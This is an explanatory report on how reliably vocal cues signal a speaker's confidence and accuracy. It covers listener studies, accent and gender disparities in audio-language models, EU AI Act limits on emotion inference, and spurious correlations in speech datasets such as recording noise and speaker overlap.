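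**Confidence and accuracy.** Felt certainty matched correctness in 73% of Pon-Barry and Shieber's recordings, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.39 in the Lithuanian vocabulary experiment. If the voice is related to accuracy only through confidence, its correlation with accuracy is its correlation with confidence (0.42) multiplied by 0.39, or about 0.16. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies, but it is close to the 0.12 correlation between loudness and accuracy in the Lithuanian experiment. At 0.16, the voice would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

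The premise that a speaker's voice conveys certainty that the words leave out is weakest for people who speak at length. In the hesitancy videos, the transcript alone did as well as the transcript with audio. The premise is much more plausible for short answers, and Pon-Barry and Shieber's fixed sentences show that it can be true. Whether it holds for a particular product depends on how its users talk.

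Pon-Barry and Shieber noticed that some people sounded like radio broadcasters even when they felt unsure, while others spoke meekly when they felt certain. When both were classified simply as certain or uncertain, how people sounded matched how they felt in only 64% of recordings. An average result on unseen speakers can therefore hide people for whom vocal cues fail.

Some hesitancy systems try to adjust for the individual. *CF-Net* (2026) normalises the features by speaker, so that a habitually flat voice doesn't look like a mismatch with the words. The prompt in *Knowledge-Guided Multimodal Reasoning over Interacting Streams for Video-Level Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) defines hesitancy relative to the person's baseline. Both need other recordings of the same person. Even a perfect correction doesn't help if someone sounds the same whether or not they are sure.

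A model can detect a cue without using it, as the poor descriptions of "confused" speech in *Heard but Not Heeded* showed. A good score on a general audio benchmark is weak evidence that a model uses the cue, because audio-language models keep 60% to 72% of their performance without the audio, according to work cited in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*. Developers can test this directly with counterfactual pairs.

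### What a 60% reliable cue is worth

Suppose that the witnesses' answers are right 75% of the time, and that the voice is 60% reliable in both directions. That is, 60% of right answers sound sure and 60% of wrong answers sound unsure. Of 100 answers, 75 are right, and 45 of those sound sure. Of the 25 wrong answers, 10 sound sure. The chance that a sure-sounding answer is right is therefore

45 ÷ (45 + 10) = 82%

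The other 30 right answers and 15 wrong ones sound unsure, so the chance that an unsure-sounding answer is right is

30 ÷ (30 + 15) = 67%

The cue shifts the estimate by seven or eight points, and even the hesitant answer is twice as likely to be right as wrong. An assistant that must only accept or reject answers would accept both. The voice changes the assistant's behaviour only if its threshold lies between the two estimates, for example if it double-checks any answer with less than a 70% chance of being right. A reliability of 60% may also be too high for a single answer, since the program in the flashed-word experiment did only slightly better than guessing.

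If the words already convey the doubt, the assistant can count it twice. Suppose the witness answers "I think late sixties", and this hedge lowers the estimate from 75% to 67%, as much as an unsure voice would. If the hesitant voice only reflects the same doubt, the estimate should stay at 67%. An assistant that treats the voice as separate evidence counts the doubt again and lowers the estimate to 57%.

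Now suppose a particular speaker sounds sure half the time, whether right or wrong, so the cue carries no information. Of this person's 75 right answers, 37.5 sound sure on average, as do 12.5 of the 25 wrong ones. A sure-sounding answer therefore has a 37.5 ÷ 50, or 75%, chance of being right, and so does an unsure-sounding one. An assistant should ignore this speaker's voice. If it still applies the 60% rule, it will trust the sure-sounding answers too much and the unsure-sounding ones too little.

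The Brier score measures this error as the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Estimating 75% every time scores 0.1875. Using the cue improves the score by 0.0057 for speakers whose voices are 60% reliable and worsens it by 0.0058 for speakers whose voices carry no information.

If the two groups are the same size, the gains and losses cancel out, so the assistant would do just as well ignoring the voice. A developer who can't tell the groups apart should treat the cue as 55% reliable, the average of 60% and 50%. A confident voice then raises the estimate from 75% to 79%, and an unsure one lowers it to 71%.

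## When the same cue means something different

An assistant that relies on vocal cues does badly with speakers whose voices carry no information about their accuracy. It can also mistake the cause of an informative cue, for example by hearing doubt when a witness pauses to find an English word. People make the same kind of mistake, and experiments on listeners help explain why.

### One signature for doubt and for lying

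Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, looked for the cues that make a voice sound certain or honest. They used reverse correlation because actors would have reproduced their own ideas of certainty. They changed recordings at random, asked listeners to judge them, and worked out which changes had influenced the judgments.

The researchers started with invented words such as "bazin", flattened the pitch and evened out the loudness and length. They then varied pitch, loudness and speed at random within each word. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs, each made up of two versions of the same word in the same voice, and chose the version that sounded more certain. In another session a week apart, they heard the same pairs and chose the version that sounded more like a lie. For each listener, the researchers compared the average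 pitch, loudness and speed of the chosen and rejected versions at successive points in the word. If the versions judged doubtful ended at a higher pitch than the others, final pitch had influenced that listener's judgments.

The results for certainty and honesty were nearly the same. Voices sounded less certain and less honest when the pitch rose, the word started quietly, the speech was slow, and pitch and speed varied a lot. Average pitch made no reliable difference. Listeners picked the same version as certain and as honest in 61.4% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That is fairly close to the highest agreement to be expected, because listeners repeated their own choice only 66% to 70% of the time when the same pair came up twice in one task.

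Nobody in this experiment was lying or in doubt, so it measured only how voices sound to listeners. Goupil and colleagues suggest that the signature comes from mental effort, which can slow speech and disturb its usual falling pitch. Searching for a memory takes effort, and so can inventing a story. An honest but unsure witness can therefore sound like a struggling liar. A practised liar can sound honest and sure, because fluency is at most a sign that the answer came easily.

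In a second experiment, the researchers took the original recordings of eight of the invented words and used software to make them sound sure or unsure in line with the signature. Two groups of 20 listeners heard the same sounds. The researchers told one group that the speakers had answered questions of varying difficulty, and asked them to rate how certain the speakers were. They told the other group that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing, and asked them to rate whether the speakers were lying. The table shows how many listeners interpreted the sure-sounding versions in each way.

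| What listeners believed about the speakers | Sure-sounding voice is more reliable | Sure-sounding voice is less reliable | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions of varying difficulty | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Playing poker, possibly bluffing | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Seven listeners apparently expected a bluffer to fake confidence, so they took a sure voice as a sign of lying. A model that receives only the sound can't distinguish real confidence from faked confidence, because it would also need information about what the speaker stands to gain.

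English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French rated the certainty of the same recordings much as the French listeners did. Goupil and colleagues conclude that the signature is independent of language. Their evidence is narrower, because the voices were French and the main groups of listeners all spoke European languages. They say that speakers of tone languages, and of dialects in which statements often end on a rise, still need testing. Agreement among listeners also doesn't show that speakers of every language sound this way when they are unsure.

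### Judging testimony in an unknown language

The second part of the eyewitness study by Gustafsson and colleagues tested 277 listeners in Sweden, the United States and India on 500 real statements in Swedish, half of them correct. None of the American or Indian listeners understood Swedish. Each person heard 100 statements, judged whether each was correct, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident the witness sounded. The researchers asked everyone to focus on the tone of voice and ignore the content.

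They measured accuracy with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates skill from a general tendency to believe people:

d′ = z(share of correct statements judged correct) − z(share of wrong statements judged correct)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The last column shows the correlation between listeners' ratings and the witnesses' own confidence.

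| Country | Listeners | d′ | Judged correct statements correct | Judged wrong statements correct | Correlation with witness's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 61 | 0.26 | 74% | 66% | 0.19 |
| United States | 156 | 0.15 | 61% | 55% | 0.04 |
| India | 60 | 0.21 | 67% | 61% | 0.01 |

All three groups did only slightly better than guessing. Gustafsson and colleagues reported overall accuracy of around 55%, and the shares in the table work out to 53% or 54% for each country. The differences in d′ between countries were not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the groups were equally good, especially for Sweden and the United States.

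Swedish listeners rated correct statements 0.66 points more confident than wrong ones, compared with 0.42 for Americans and 0.30 for Indians. The Swedes' ratings may have tracked accuracy more closely because they knew how Swedish normally sounds, or because they could not ignore the words.

People can rely on a vocal cue that reveals very little about the speaker. Listeners in all three countries used much the same cues. Loudness had a correlation of 0.30 with their ratings overall, but only 0.20 with the witnesses' own confidence. If loudness were the only link between the ratings and the witnesses' confidence, the two would have a correlation of about 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. The actual correlation across all listeners was 0.07.

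Listeners also interpreted pitch variation backwards. Witnesses varied their pitch slightly less when they were confident, but listeners rated speakers with more varied pitch as slightly more confident.

### Speaking a second language

Gustafsson and colleagues cite a study of witnesses who testify in a foreign language. In *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews* (2023), Raver, Lindholm and colleagues showed 121 people in Sweden a 36-second film of a stabbing and then interviewed them by video call, half in their native Swedish and half in English. The Swedish group gave an average of 36.9 correct details and 7.6 incorrect ones, and the English group gave 35.5 and 7.4, so neither group was reliably more accurate.

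The researchers then asked 202 native Swedish speakers to each watch one of 36 interviews and rate the witness's credibility from 1 to 7. Witnesses who spoke Swedish averaged 4.85 and those who spoke English averaged 4.51, a gap that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). English was also a second language for the raters, which could have lowered their ratings of the English interviews. But most witnesses in those interviews spoke English well, and Raver and colleagues expect a larger gap for less fluent speakers.

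The raters saw and heard the witnesses, so body language might have caused the difference. Raver, Lindholm and Alm (2025), in *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments*, checked this by coding twelve kinds of gesture, gaze and facial expression in the same 36 interviews. None was related to credibility or accuracy. Accent, fluency, wording and the raters' difficulty with English remain possible explanations.

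Witnesses who spoke English were also less sure of their answers, with an average confidence of 83.5%, compared with 87.1% for those who spoke Swedish. Even a system that measured felt confidence perfectly would therefore score them lower, although they were just as accurate. Correcting for this requires knowing how confidence relates to accuracy among second-language speakers.

### Politeness and rank

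People also change their pitch to suit the person they are talking to. In their review *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) describe a study in which job applicants raised their pitch when the employer seemed dominant and prestigious. The reviewers interpret this as a sign of deference. They also report experiments in which speakers seemed more confident and were more persuasive when software lowered the pitch of their voices. A respectful applicant may therefore sound less sure when giving the same answer, particularly to a senior interviewer.

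The effect of lowering the voice seems to conflict with the finding by Goupil and colleagues that average pitch made no difference. But their random pitch changes were small, typically about one semitone at each point, so a word's average pitch varied little. They suggest that average pitch matters more for judging lasting traits such as dominance, while how pitch rises and falls conveys how certain a speaker is at that moment.

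Subtracting the speaker's average pitch can remove some of the effect of deference, but only if the average comes from the same conversation. If it comes from a relaxed chat with a friend, an interview will sound high throughout. The correction also doesn't remove final rises, which may be polite or just usual in the speaker's dialect.

### Tone languages

In a tone language, pitch distinguishes words. In *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels*, Ji, Hu and Jiang (2022) studied the Wuxi dialect of eastern China, which has eight tones. They compared a flat tone with a contour tone, which they liken to the Mandarin tone that dips slightly and then rises to a high pitch. In Goupil and Aucouturier's flashed-word experiment, speakers' pitch similarly fell and then rose when they were unsure. A program trained to recognise doubt from those speakers could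 wrongly detect it in a correctly pronounced Wuxi word.

Four native speakers said 40 words in a confident, an unconfident and a neutral voice. Compared with the neutral voice, they raised their pitch and varied it more to sound unsure, and spoke louder to sound confident. They drew out the words in both cases, so length alone couldn't separate confidence from doubt.

Speakers changed their average pitch and loudness more on the flat tone, but changed the range of pitch and loudness more on the contour tone. A threshold that works for one word could therefore fail for the next. The results come from only four speakers, with an average age of 64, who were told to sound sure or unsure.

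A model also has to separate the tone of the word from the speaker's attitude, and speech encoders are still weaker at this kind of pitch contrast than native listeners. In *Prosodic ABX* (2026), people heard two recordings and chose which was more similar to a third. Japanese listeners had a 9% error rate on pitch accent, where the pitch pattern distinguishes words, compared with 19% for the best model. Mandarin listeners had a 2% error rate on tone, which was also lower than the best model's. On English stress, some models did better than people.

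Emotion recognition has a similar problem across languages. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) tested a Chinese and a German speech model. Each was accurate in its own language and much less accurate in the other, although transfer learning could restore similar accuracy. A developer moving a confidence detector to a new language will therefore probably need recordings in that language, even if some cues are shared.

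### Pauses with other causes

People who stutter sometimes have blocks, in which their speech stops while they are trying to continue. A two-second block before "late sixties" leaves the same silence in the recording as the second witness's hesitation, even if the speaker knew the answer at once.

*VocalBench-DF* (2025), a benchmark of disfluent speech, separates disruptions that come from the speaker, such as repetitions and frequent pauses, from those caused by the surroundings, such as noise or people talking over each other. A confidence detector needs a finer distinction, because a speaker's pause can come from a stutter, a search for a word or doubt.

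*Reasoning Beyond Transcription* (2026) tested audio-language models on interviews with children who stutter. The researchers used hand-made annotations to count repetitions, drawn-out sounds, blocks and filled pauses such as "um", then grouped the interviews by how often these occurred. The faithfulness of the models' summaries varied more between groups than their accuracy on reasoning questions. These scores measure how well the models understood the children, so a model could summarise an interview correctly and still mistake stuttering for uncertainty.

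Standardising pauses by speaker would help with someone who pauses about equally often all the time. It would help less with someone who stutters, because stuttering can be much worse in some situations, such as on the telephone.

Hesitation can even make a speaker seem more capable. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people played a game with a voice agent that spoke either fluently or with hesitations. Participants tended to rate the hesitant agent as more competent and dependable. The researchers had expected it to seem less competent, and they suggest it was rated higher because hesitations suited an uncertain game. Listeners may judge a hesitant person differently.

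### Performed confidence

Many people have practice sounding sure. Jiang, a researcher on voice and the brain, describes recordings in which six actors and public speakers delivered statements in confident, nearly confident, unconfident and neutral voices. Sixty listeners gave the confident versions an average rating of 4.5, the nearly confident ones 3.5 and the unconfident ones 2.3. Their ratings matched the voice the speakers performed, whatever the speakers believed about the statements.

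The neutral versions scored 4.0, closer to the confident versions than to the unconfident ones. Listeners seem to assume that a speaker is fairly sure unless something in the voice suggests otherwise. A model that labels every voice without signs of doubt as "confident" would treat this assumption as evidence of the speaker's confidence.

Performed confidence also doesn't always sound the same. The confident voices in Jiang's recordings were quieter than the unconfident ones, but the review by Guyer and colleagues cites several studies, including one by Jiang and a colleague, in which confident speakers were louder. Loudness was the most consistent cue in the experiments on spontaneous answers, so a model trained on one set of actors could learn the reverse of the relationship between loudness and confidence in ordinary speech.

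Goupil and colleagues made recordings of meaningless words sound more certain by using software to change their pitch, loudness and timing. A caller could in principle do the same to fool an automated system, without being a skilled speaker. When everyone puts on a confident voice, it no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and an assistant that keeps trusting it will favour the people who are best at sounding confident.

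### How audio-language models treat different speakers

To interpret a cue fairly, a model must first recognise words and delivery equally well for different speakers. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested this in two commercial voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. They generated 120 sentences in four speaking styles and 24 synthetic voices that differed in gender, age and accent, which gave 11,520 recordings per model. The models had to answer a comprehension question about each sentence and recognise the speaking style.

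| Measure | gpt-realtime-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, General American accent | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Comprehension, Indian accent | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Comprehension, Spanish accent | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Comprehension, Mandarin accent | 88.1% | 89.8% |
| Style recognised, female voices | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| Style recognised, male voices | 65.2% | 67.9% |

The gaps in accuracy look small, but both models made about 1.9 times as many comprehension errors with the Mandarin accent as with the American one. They were also five or six points less accurate at recognising speaking style in male voices, so a product that relied on tone would misread men more often.

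Shamsaie and Modarressi also measured how much the models' replies changed with the voice alone:

R = (change in reply when only the voice changes) ÷ (change in reply when only the text changes)

R, which excludes the variation that appears when the same sentence is generated again, was 0.23 for gpt-realtime-2 and 0.19 for Gemini. The measure includes the pitch, energy and speed of the spoken reply, so part of the change may be harmless, such as speaking more slowly to an older person.

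One Google speech generator produced all the voices, and it may render some accents badly. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the effect isn't peculiar to Google's own model, because OpenAI's model also shows a gap. But poor synthetic accents could still be a cause, since they would make any model's comprehension worse. Shamsaie and Modarressi also found similar differences between groups when they tested open encoders on real speech, which makes it less likely that the generator explains everything.

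*VIBE* (2026) found that models' answers differed by accent in two separate collections of recordings of real people. Models whose answers varied most with accent in one collection tended to vary most in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The differences were largest when the model gave advice and smallest when it reviewed job candidates. The second collection had only 24 speakers, but most of the larger differences were statistically significant.

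A company that checks a model only for rudeness may miss unequal treatment. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), answers tied on respectfulness in 88% of comparisons, but their helpfulness varied with the speaker's accent. One model, LFM2-Audio, scored highest on helpfulness for Southern British speakers and lowest for Eastern European ones.

The way a question is spoken can also affect a model's answer when it shouldn't. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that changing the speed of a spoken question biased models' answers more than changing its volume. Speed is also the cue whose link to confidence reversed between the laboratory studies, so a model that responds to it may be using a cue with no fixed meaning.

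*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models use a speaker's age and gender appropriately. It counts adapting to the speaker as desirable only if the user asked for it. By that standard, the training method in *ParaS2S* encourages the wrong behaviour, because it rewards replies tailored to the speaker's gender without a request. Other researchers would call such replies considerate, so scores on these benchmarks depend partly on a choice of values.

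The models often recognised a speaker's gender and, less reliably, age, but most adapted poorly when asked to. Stating the speaker's age or gender in the prompt helped them adapt but also strengthened stereotypes about women and elderly people. The stereotypes persisted when the models received a transcript instead of audio, so they probably came largely from the underlying text model. A developer who adds a label such as "elderly, hesitant" to a transcript may therefore trigger assumptions that have little to do with the voice.

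### Legal and company limits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 extend the workplace ban to job applicants. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a call centre that analyzes its customers' emotions, although other rules in the Act may apply.

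Recital 44 of the Act justifies the ban partly on the ground that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does so inconsistently. The same objection applies to inferring confidence, but it is less clear whether the ban covers that.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. Its open-ended list of emotions includes embarrassment, excitement and satisfaction, but not confidence. In its guidelines, the Commission favours a broad reading and treats a student's interest and attention as covered, which suggests that a system rating how confident a student sounds could be covered too.

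Confidence can also arguably be treated differently from emotion. Someone who is sure that a man was in his sixties is making a judgment about their own memory, and can do so without feeling any particular emotion. The Act also excludes merely detecting obvious features, such as a raised voice or a whisper, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. A vocabulary program that uses a two-second delay to decide when to repeat a word is easier to defend on these grounds than software that scores job applicants for self-assurance. The distinction is harder to maintain for labels such as "hesitant" or "nervous", which describe a person's state more than their knowledge.

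The workplace and education ban does not cover police interviews. The Act classifies AI systems that police use to assess the reliability of evidence as high-risk, so they are allowed if they meet requirements such as testing and human oversight. A tool that rated witnesses by their voices could fall into this category.

In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI described training the model to refuse requests for judgments that a voice can't support, such as how intelligent the speaker is. For traits that can plausibly be heard, such as an accent, the model was meant to give a hedged answer. Confidence falls between these categories, because a listener can hear how sure someone sounds but not whether they are right. Describing what was heard, such as "the speaker paused before answering", would be safer than judging whether the answer is correct.

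## Spurious correlations in speech data

Besides the speaker's doubt, a recording captures the room, the microphone, the speaker's identity and the interviewer's questions. If one of these happens to correlate with the label in the training data, a model can learn it instead of the voice cue. These misleading correlations come from how the data was collected, whereas the cues in the last section changed meaning because people speak differently.

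A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in one dataset and fails when speakers, recordings or situations change. In terms of probabilities:

P(label | feature) in training ≠ P(label | feature) in use

Suppose researchers interview all the unsure witnesses in a room with a noisy fan and all the sure ones in a quiet room. In the training data, 100% of the witnesses recorded with fan noise are unsure. In a police station where the fan always runs and a quarter of witnesses are unsure, the figure is 25%.

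The inequality also holds when only the base rate changes, so it doesn't prove by itself that a cue is spurious. In the section on estimating confidence, a sure voice that was 60% reliable meant an 82% chance of a right answer when 75% of all answers were right. If only half of all answers are right, the same voice means a 60% chance. The cue is as reliable as before, and the developer only has to correct for the new base rate. That correction doesn't help with the fan, because its noise carries no information about the witness.

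In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) define spurious correlations as associations that come from biases in the dataset and not from a genuine relationship. They stress that test recordings from the same collection can't expose the problem, because those recordings contain the same association.

### Average pitch as a stand-in for doubt

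Typical male and female voices average about 120 Hz and 210 Hz in pitch, a gap of 12 × log2(210/120), or 9.7 semitones. That is more than twice the second witness's four-semitone rise. Averaging pitch over the whole answer makes the contrast greater, because a steady four-semitone climb over the last quarter raises the average by only half a semitone.

Suppose a training set has 100 answers from men and 100 from women, and the women got harder questions. Of the women's answers, 80 are unsure, compared with 20 of the men's. If the men's and women's voices don't overlap in pitch, a classifier that receives only average pitch in hertz can label every voice above 159 Hz "unsure" and be right 80% of the time. Because it detects the speaker's sex rather than doubt, its accuracy falls to 50% when men and women are unsure equally often. It also misses a man whose pitch rises from 120 to 151 Hz when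 he is in doubt, because he stays below the threshold.

Subtracting each speaker's average pitch removes the 9.7-semitone difference. A man and a woman who each end an answer four semitones above their average then have the same final pitch value. But the women's answers in the training set are still mostly unsure, so any other feature that differs by sex helps the classifier predict the label. Sawhney, Aggarwal and Shah (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Bias in the Multimodal Analysis*, compared male and female executives on 26 voice measures and found significant differences in 13, including every measure of jitter and shimmer.

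Standardising all the voice measures deals with those differences, but not with differences in the words. Booth, Hickman and Subburaj (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, standardised the features of automated video interviews by gender. This made gender harder to predict from the voice and the image, but not from the words. Removing the features that differed by gender worked better, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Neither method transfers directly to an audio-language model, because its encoder receives the whole sound rather than a list of features.

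Standardising by speaker can also distort a genuine cue when some speakers are unsure more often than others. Suppose everyone's pitch rises by four semitones when they are unsure and stays level when they are sure. A woman who is unsure in 80% of her answers has an average rise of 3.2 semitones, so her unsure answers are only 0.8 above her average. A man who is unsure in 20% of his answers has an average rise of 0.8, so his unsure answers are 3.2 above. A threshold of two semitones above average would detect his unsure answers but not hers. Taking each person's baseline from neutral speech, such as a text read aloud, avoids this problem.

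Sometimes a link between sex and a label partly reflects a real difference. In the smartphone recordings used in *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity*, women make up 38% of the patients but 75% of the healthy controls, and the patients are on average 14 years older. Parkinson's disease is more common in men and in old age, but that can't explain why three quarters of the controls are women. A program that labeled every man a patient and every woman healthy would be right for 62% of the patients and 75% of the controls without detecting any sign of the disease.

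### Diagnoses from silence

The clearest case of a recording artefact comes from dementia research. The Pitt corpus, which 543 papers had cited by 2024, contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing the same picture. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that a classifier trained on only the silent parts of these recordings was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the full recordings. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

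They also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's. It still got the participant's diagnosis right 83.1% of the time. On a Mandarin dataset, the same two experiments gave 57.3% and 64.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy on the Pitt corpus to background noise and other recording conditions.

After they removed steady noise and equalised the volume, accuracy on the silent parts fell to 63.1%. That is probably no better than guessing, because 168 of the 267 recordings, one per person, came from patients, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would score about 63%. Accuracy on the full recordings fell to 82%, about the level other teams reach on cleaned versions of the corpus. Roughly 15 points of the original score therefore seem to have come from the room or the equipment.

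Jouaiti and Ma (September 2026) followed this up in *All I Hear is Noise?* with five other clinical collections. They compared classifiers trained on full recordings with classifiers trained only on the parts a speech detector marked as non-speech. The table gives their results with the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0. The score is weighted F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. The number of test speakers is an estimate based on the 20% of speakers they set aside for testing.

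| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Non-speech only | Non-speech, after noise removal | Test speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (slurred or weak speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Extended DAIC | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 55 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 26 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 7 |
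| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 22 |

Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often does as well as speech, but the five rows don't support this equally. For depression, always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, so the 0.74 that both classifiers scored may only mean that neither learned much. In MDVR-KCL, silence did no better than guessing. The TORGO result is based on about three people. In NeuroVoz, where everyone used the same equipment, the non-speech parts could include breaths or very quiet speech, which might be genuine signs of the disease.

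The UCLASS row is the most useful because its label is the recording location. A classifier could use the silent parts of a recording to identify where it was made, which becomes a problem when patients and controls, or sure and unsure witnesses, are recorded in different places.

### The same speakers in training and testing

A model can also learn who is speaking, which inflates its score if the same people appear in the training and the test data.

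Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how speaker overlap between training and test data affects depression detection. They used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of interviews with 189 people, 56 of them depressed. They kept the size of the training set and the 714 test segments fixed, and varied only whether the training set included other segments from the same 38 test speakers. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model was 97.65% accurate with these speakers in the training set and 58.74% accurate without them. Since about 70% of the participants were not depressed, always answering "not depressed" may be more accurate than the model was without the overlap.

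The same model could identify the speaker of a segment 91% of the time, compared with 2.6% by guessing. Yeh and colleagues tried to remove this ability with adversarial training, which rewards the encoder for making speakers harder to tell apart. Speaker recognition accuracy fell to 67%, but accuracy on unseen speakers rose only to 62.36%.

*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (July 2026) reported that splitting Mandarin recordings into training and test sets by segment instead of by speaker raised a simple classifier's F1 from 0.628 to 0.856. The paper adds that segment-level splits are widespread, so readers can't compare many published scores with those from stricter tests.

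Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, measured pitch, pitch range, energy and duration word by word in four collections. They averaged each measure over many words and compared two halves of each person's speech. In the two clinical collections, correlations between the halves ranged from 0.84 to 0.996. The averages therefore described the person, and perhaps the microphone, very consistently, which is why identity is so easy to learn from prosody. The averages' correlation with the severity of depression or post-traumatic stress never exceeded 0.15.

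One of the collections also had daily video diaries, so each person could be compared with their own average. Across 5,311 daily recordings, a person's deviations from that average had a correlation of at most 0.04 with their symptoms that day. Felt confidence may behave differently, since it changes from one answer to the next and several experiments found it in the voice after standardising by speaker.

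### Questions and scripts that give away the label

In an interview, the interviewer's questions can reveal the label. *DAIC-WOZ* (April 2024), a paper named after the collection it examines, reported that the questions asked by Ellie, the collection's animated interviewer, made depressed participants easy to identify. A hidden person chose Ellie's lines from a fixed list, often in response to what the participant had just said.

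Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues extended the work to two more collections, one of them Italian, in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (March 2026). They trained text classifiers on only the participant's words or only the interviewer's. On the Italian interviews, a transformer model scored an average F1 of 0.98 from the interviewer's words and 0.79 from the participant's. In the English interviews, the evidence was concentrated around a few questions, such as "Do you still go to therapy now?" The interviewer's next questions depended on the answer, so the interviewer's words revealed information about what the participant had said.

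The researchers computed those scores on the same data they used to choose their model settings. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the transformer scored 0.53 with the interviewer's words and 0.68 with the participant's, while a keyword-based model scored 0.62 and 0.59. The interviewer's words therefore do better only in some cases, but a classifier without access to the participant's words shouldn't come close to one with access in any of them.

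An audio-language model given a whole interview receives both speakers' voices. If the interviewer asks "Are you sure?" only after hesitant answers, the model can learn to label an answer "unsure" from the follow-up. It will then fail when it has to judge an answer before the interviewer has replied.

Acting scripts create a similar link between words and emotion labels. *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (2022) notes that the emotion dataset IEMOCAP has a scripted and an improvised part. When several actors perform the same angry scene, a model can learn to recognize the angry lines by their words, without using the actors' voices.

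### Who is speaking on an earnings call

Companies hold quarterly earnings calls to discuss their results with analysts, and researchers use the recordings to forecast how much the share price will fluctuate. Sawhney and colleagues examined one such audio model on 559 calls from 2017, in which about 12% of the speakers were women. When it forecast fluctuations over three days, its error was 0.684 for male speakers and 1.059 for female speakers. They argue that the model is less accurate for women because the data contain few of them and their voices differ from men's.

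The voice can't be the main cause, though, because the version that received only the transcript had errors of 0.615 for men and 0.943 for women. With or without audio, the error for women was about one and a half times that for men. The test set had only about 16 calls with female speakers, so a few unusual companies could account for much of the gap. *AMA-LSTM* (2024) also attributes gender bias in such models to the shortage of female examples, and *The Sound of Risk* (2025) warns of demographic bias because its speakers are mostly men.

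Yu, Liu and He (2024) collected 1,800 transcripts from 90 companies and showed in *Same Company, Same Signal* that a company's average fluctuation after its past calls predicted the fluctuation after its next call better than any model that used transcripts. The models' predictions closely followed this average, and transcripts from the same company resembled each other. The models had largely learned which company was speaking, which helps with companies they have already processed but is not information about the new call.

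Chen and Zhang tried to rule this out in *Lie to me* (September 2026). They used the audio of 1,039 calls to predict which companies would later announce a late financial filing, and always tested on companies absent from the training data. Their best single run had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random late filer above a random punctual one, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model's checklist of evasive answers, applied to the transcript, reached 0.55. When Chen and Zhang swapped the audio between calls, the score fell to 0.48, and they conclude that the model detects how managers deliver their answers.

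The swap shows that the prediction depends on the particular recording, but it does not show which part of the recording matters. Companies that file late may be smaller, hold shorter calls and use worse phone lines. Call length alone gave an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC was still 0.83 after shuffling the audio vectors within each call, which fits a constant property such as line quality or the speaker's voice at least as well as it fits the timing of evasive answers. The vectors also encode the spoken words, which the checklist only partly covers. Chen and Zhang did not report a test on the silent parts.

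### Planting a cough

Nobody knows exactly what the model learned in these natural cases, so researchers can plant a shortcut and check whether a method finds it. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added a cough at a random point to every "happy" clip in IEMOCAP and to no others. A classifier's AUROC for detecting "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

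They then used an explanation method that needs no access to the inside of the model:

1. Cut a clip into segments of 100 milliseconds.
2. Make many copies, silencing a different set of segments in each.
3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the log-odds of its original answer, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), where P is the probability it gives that answer.
4. Train a second, simpler model to predict these scores from which segments were silent. The segments that matter most to this model are the explanation.

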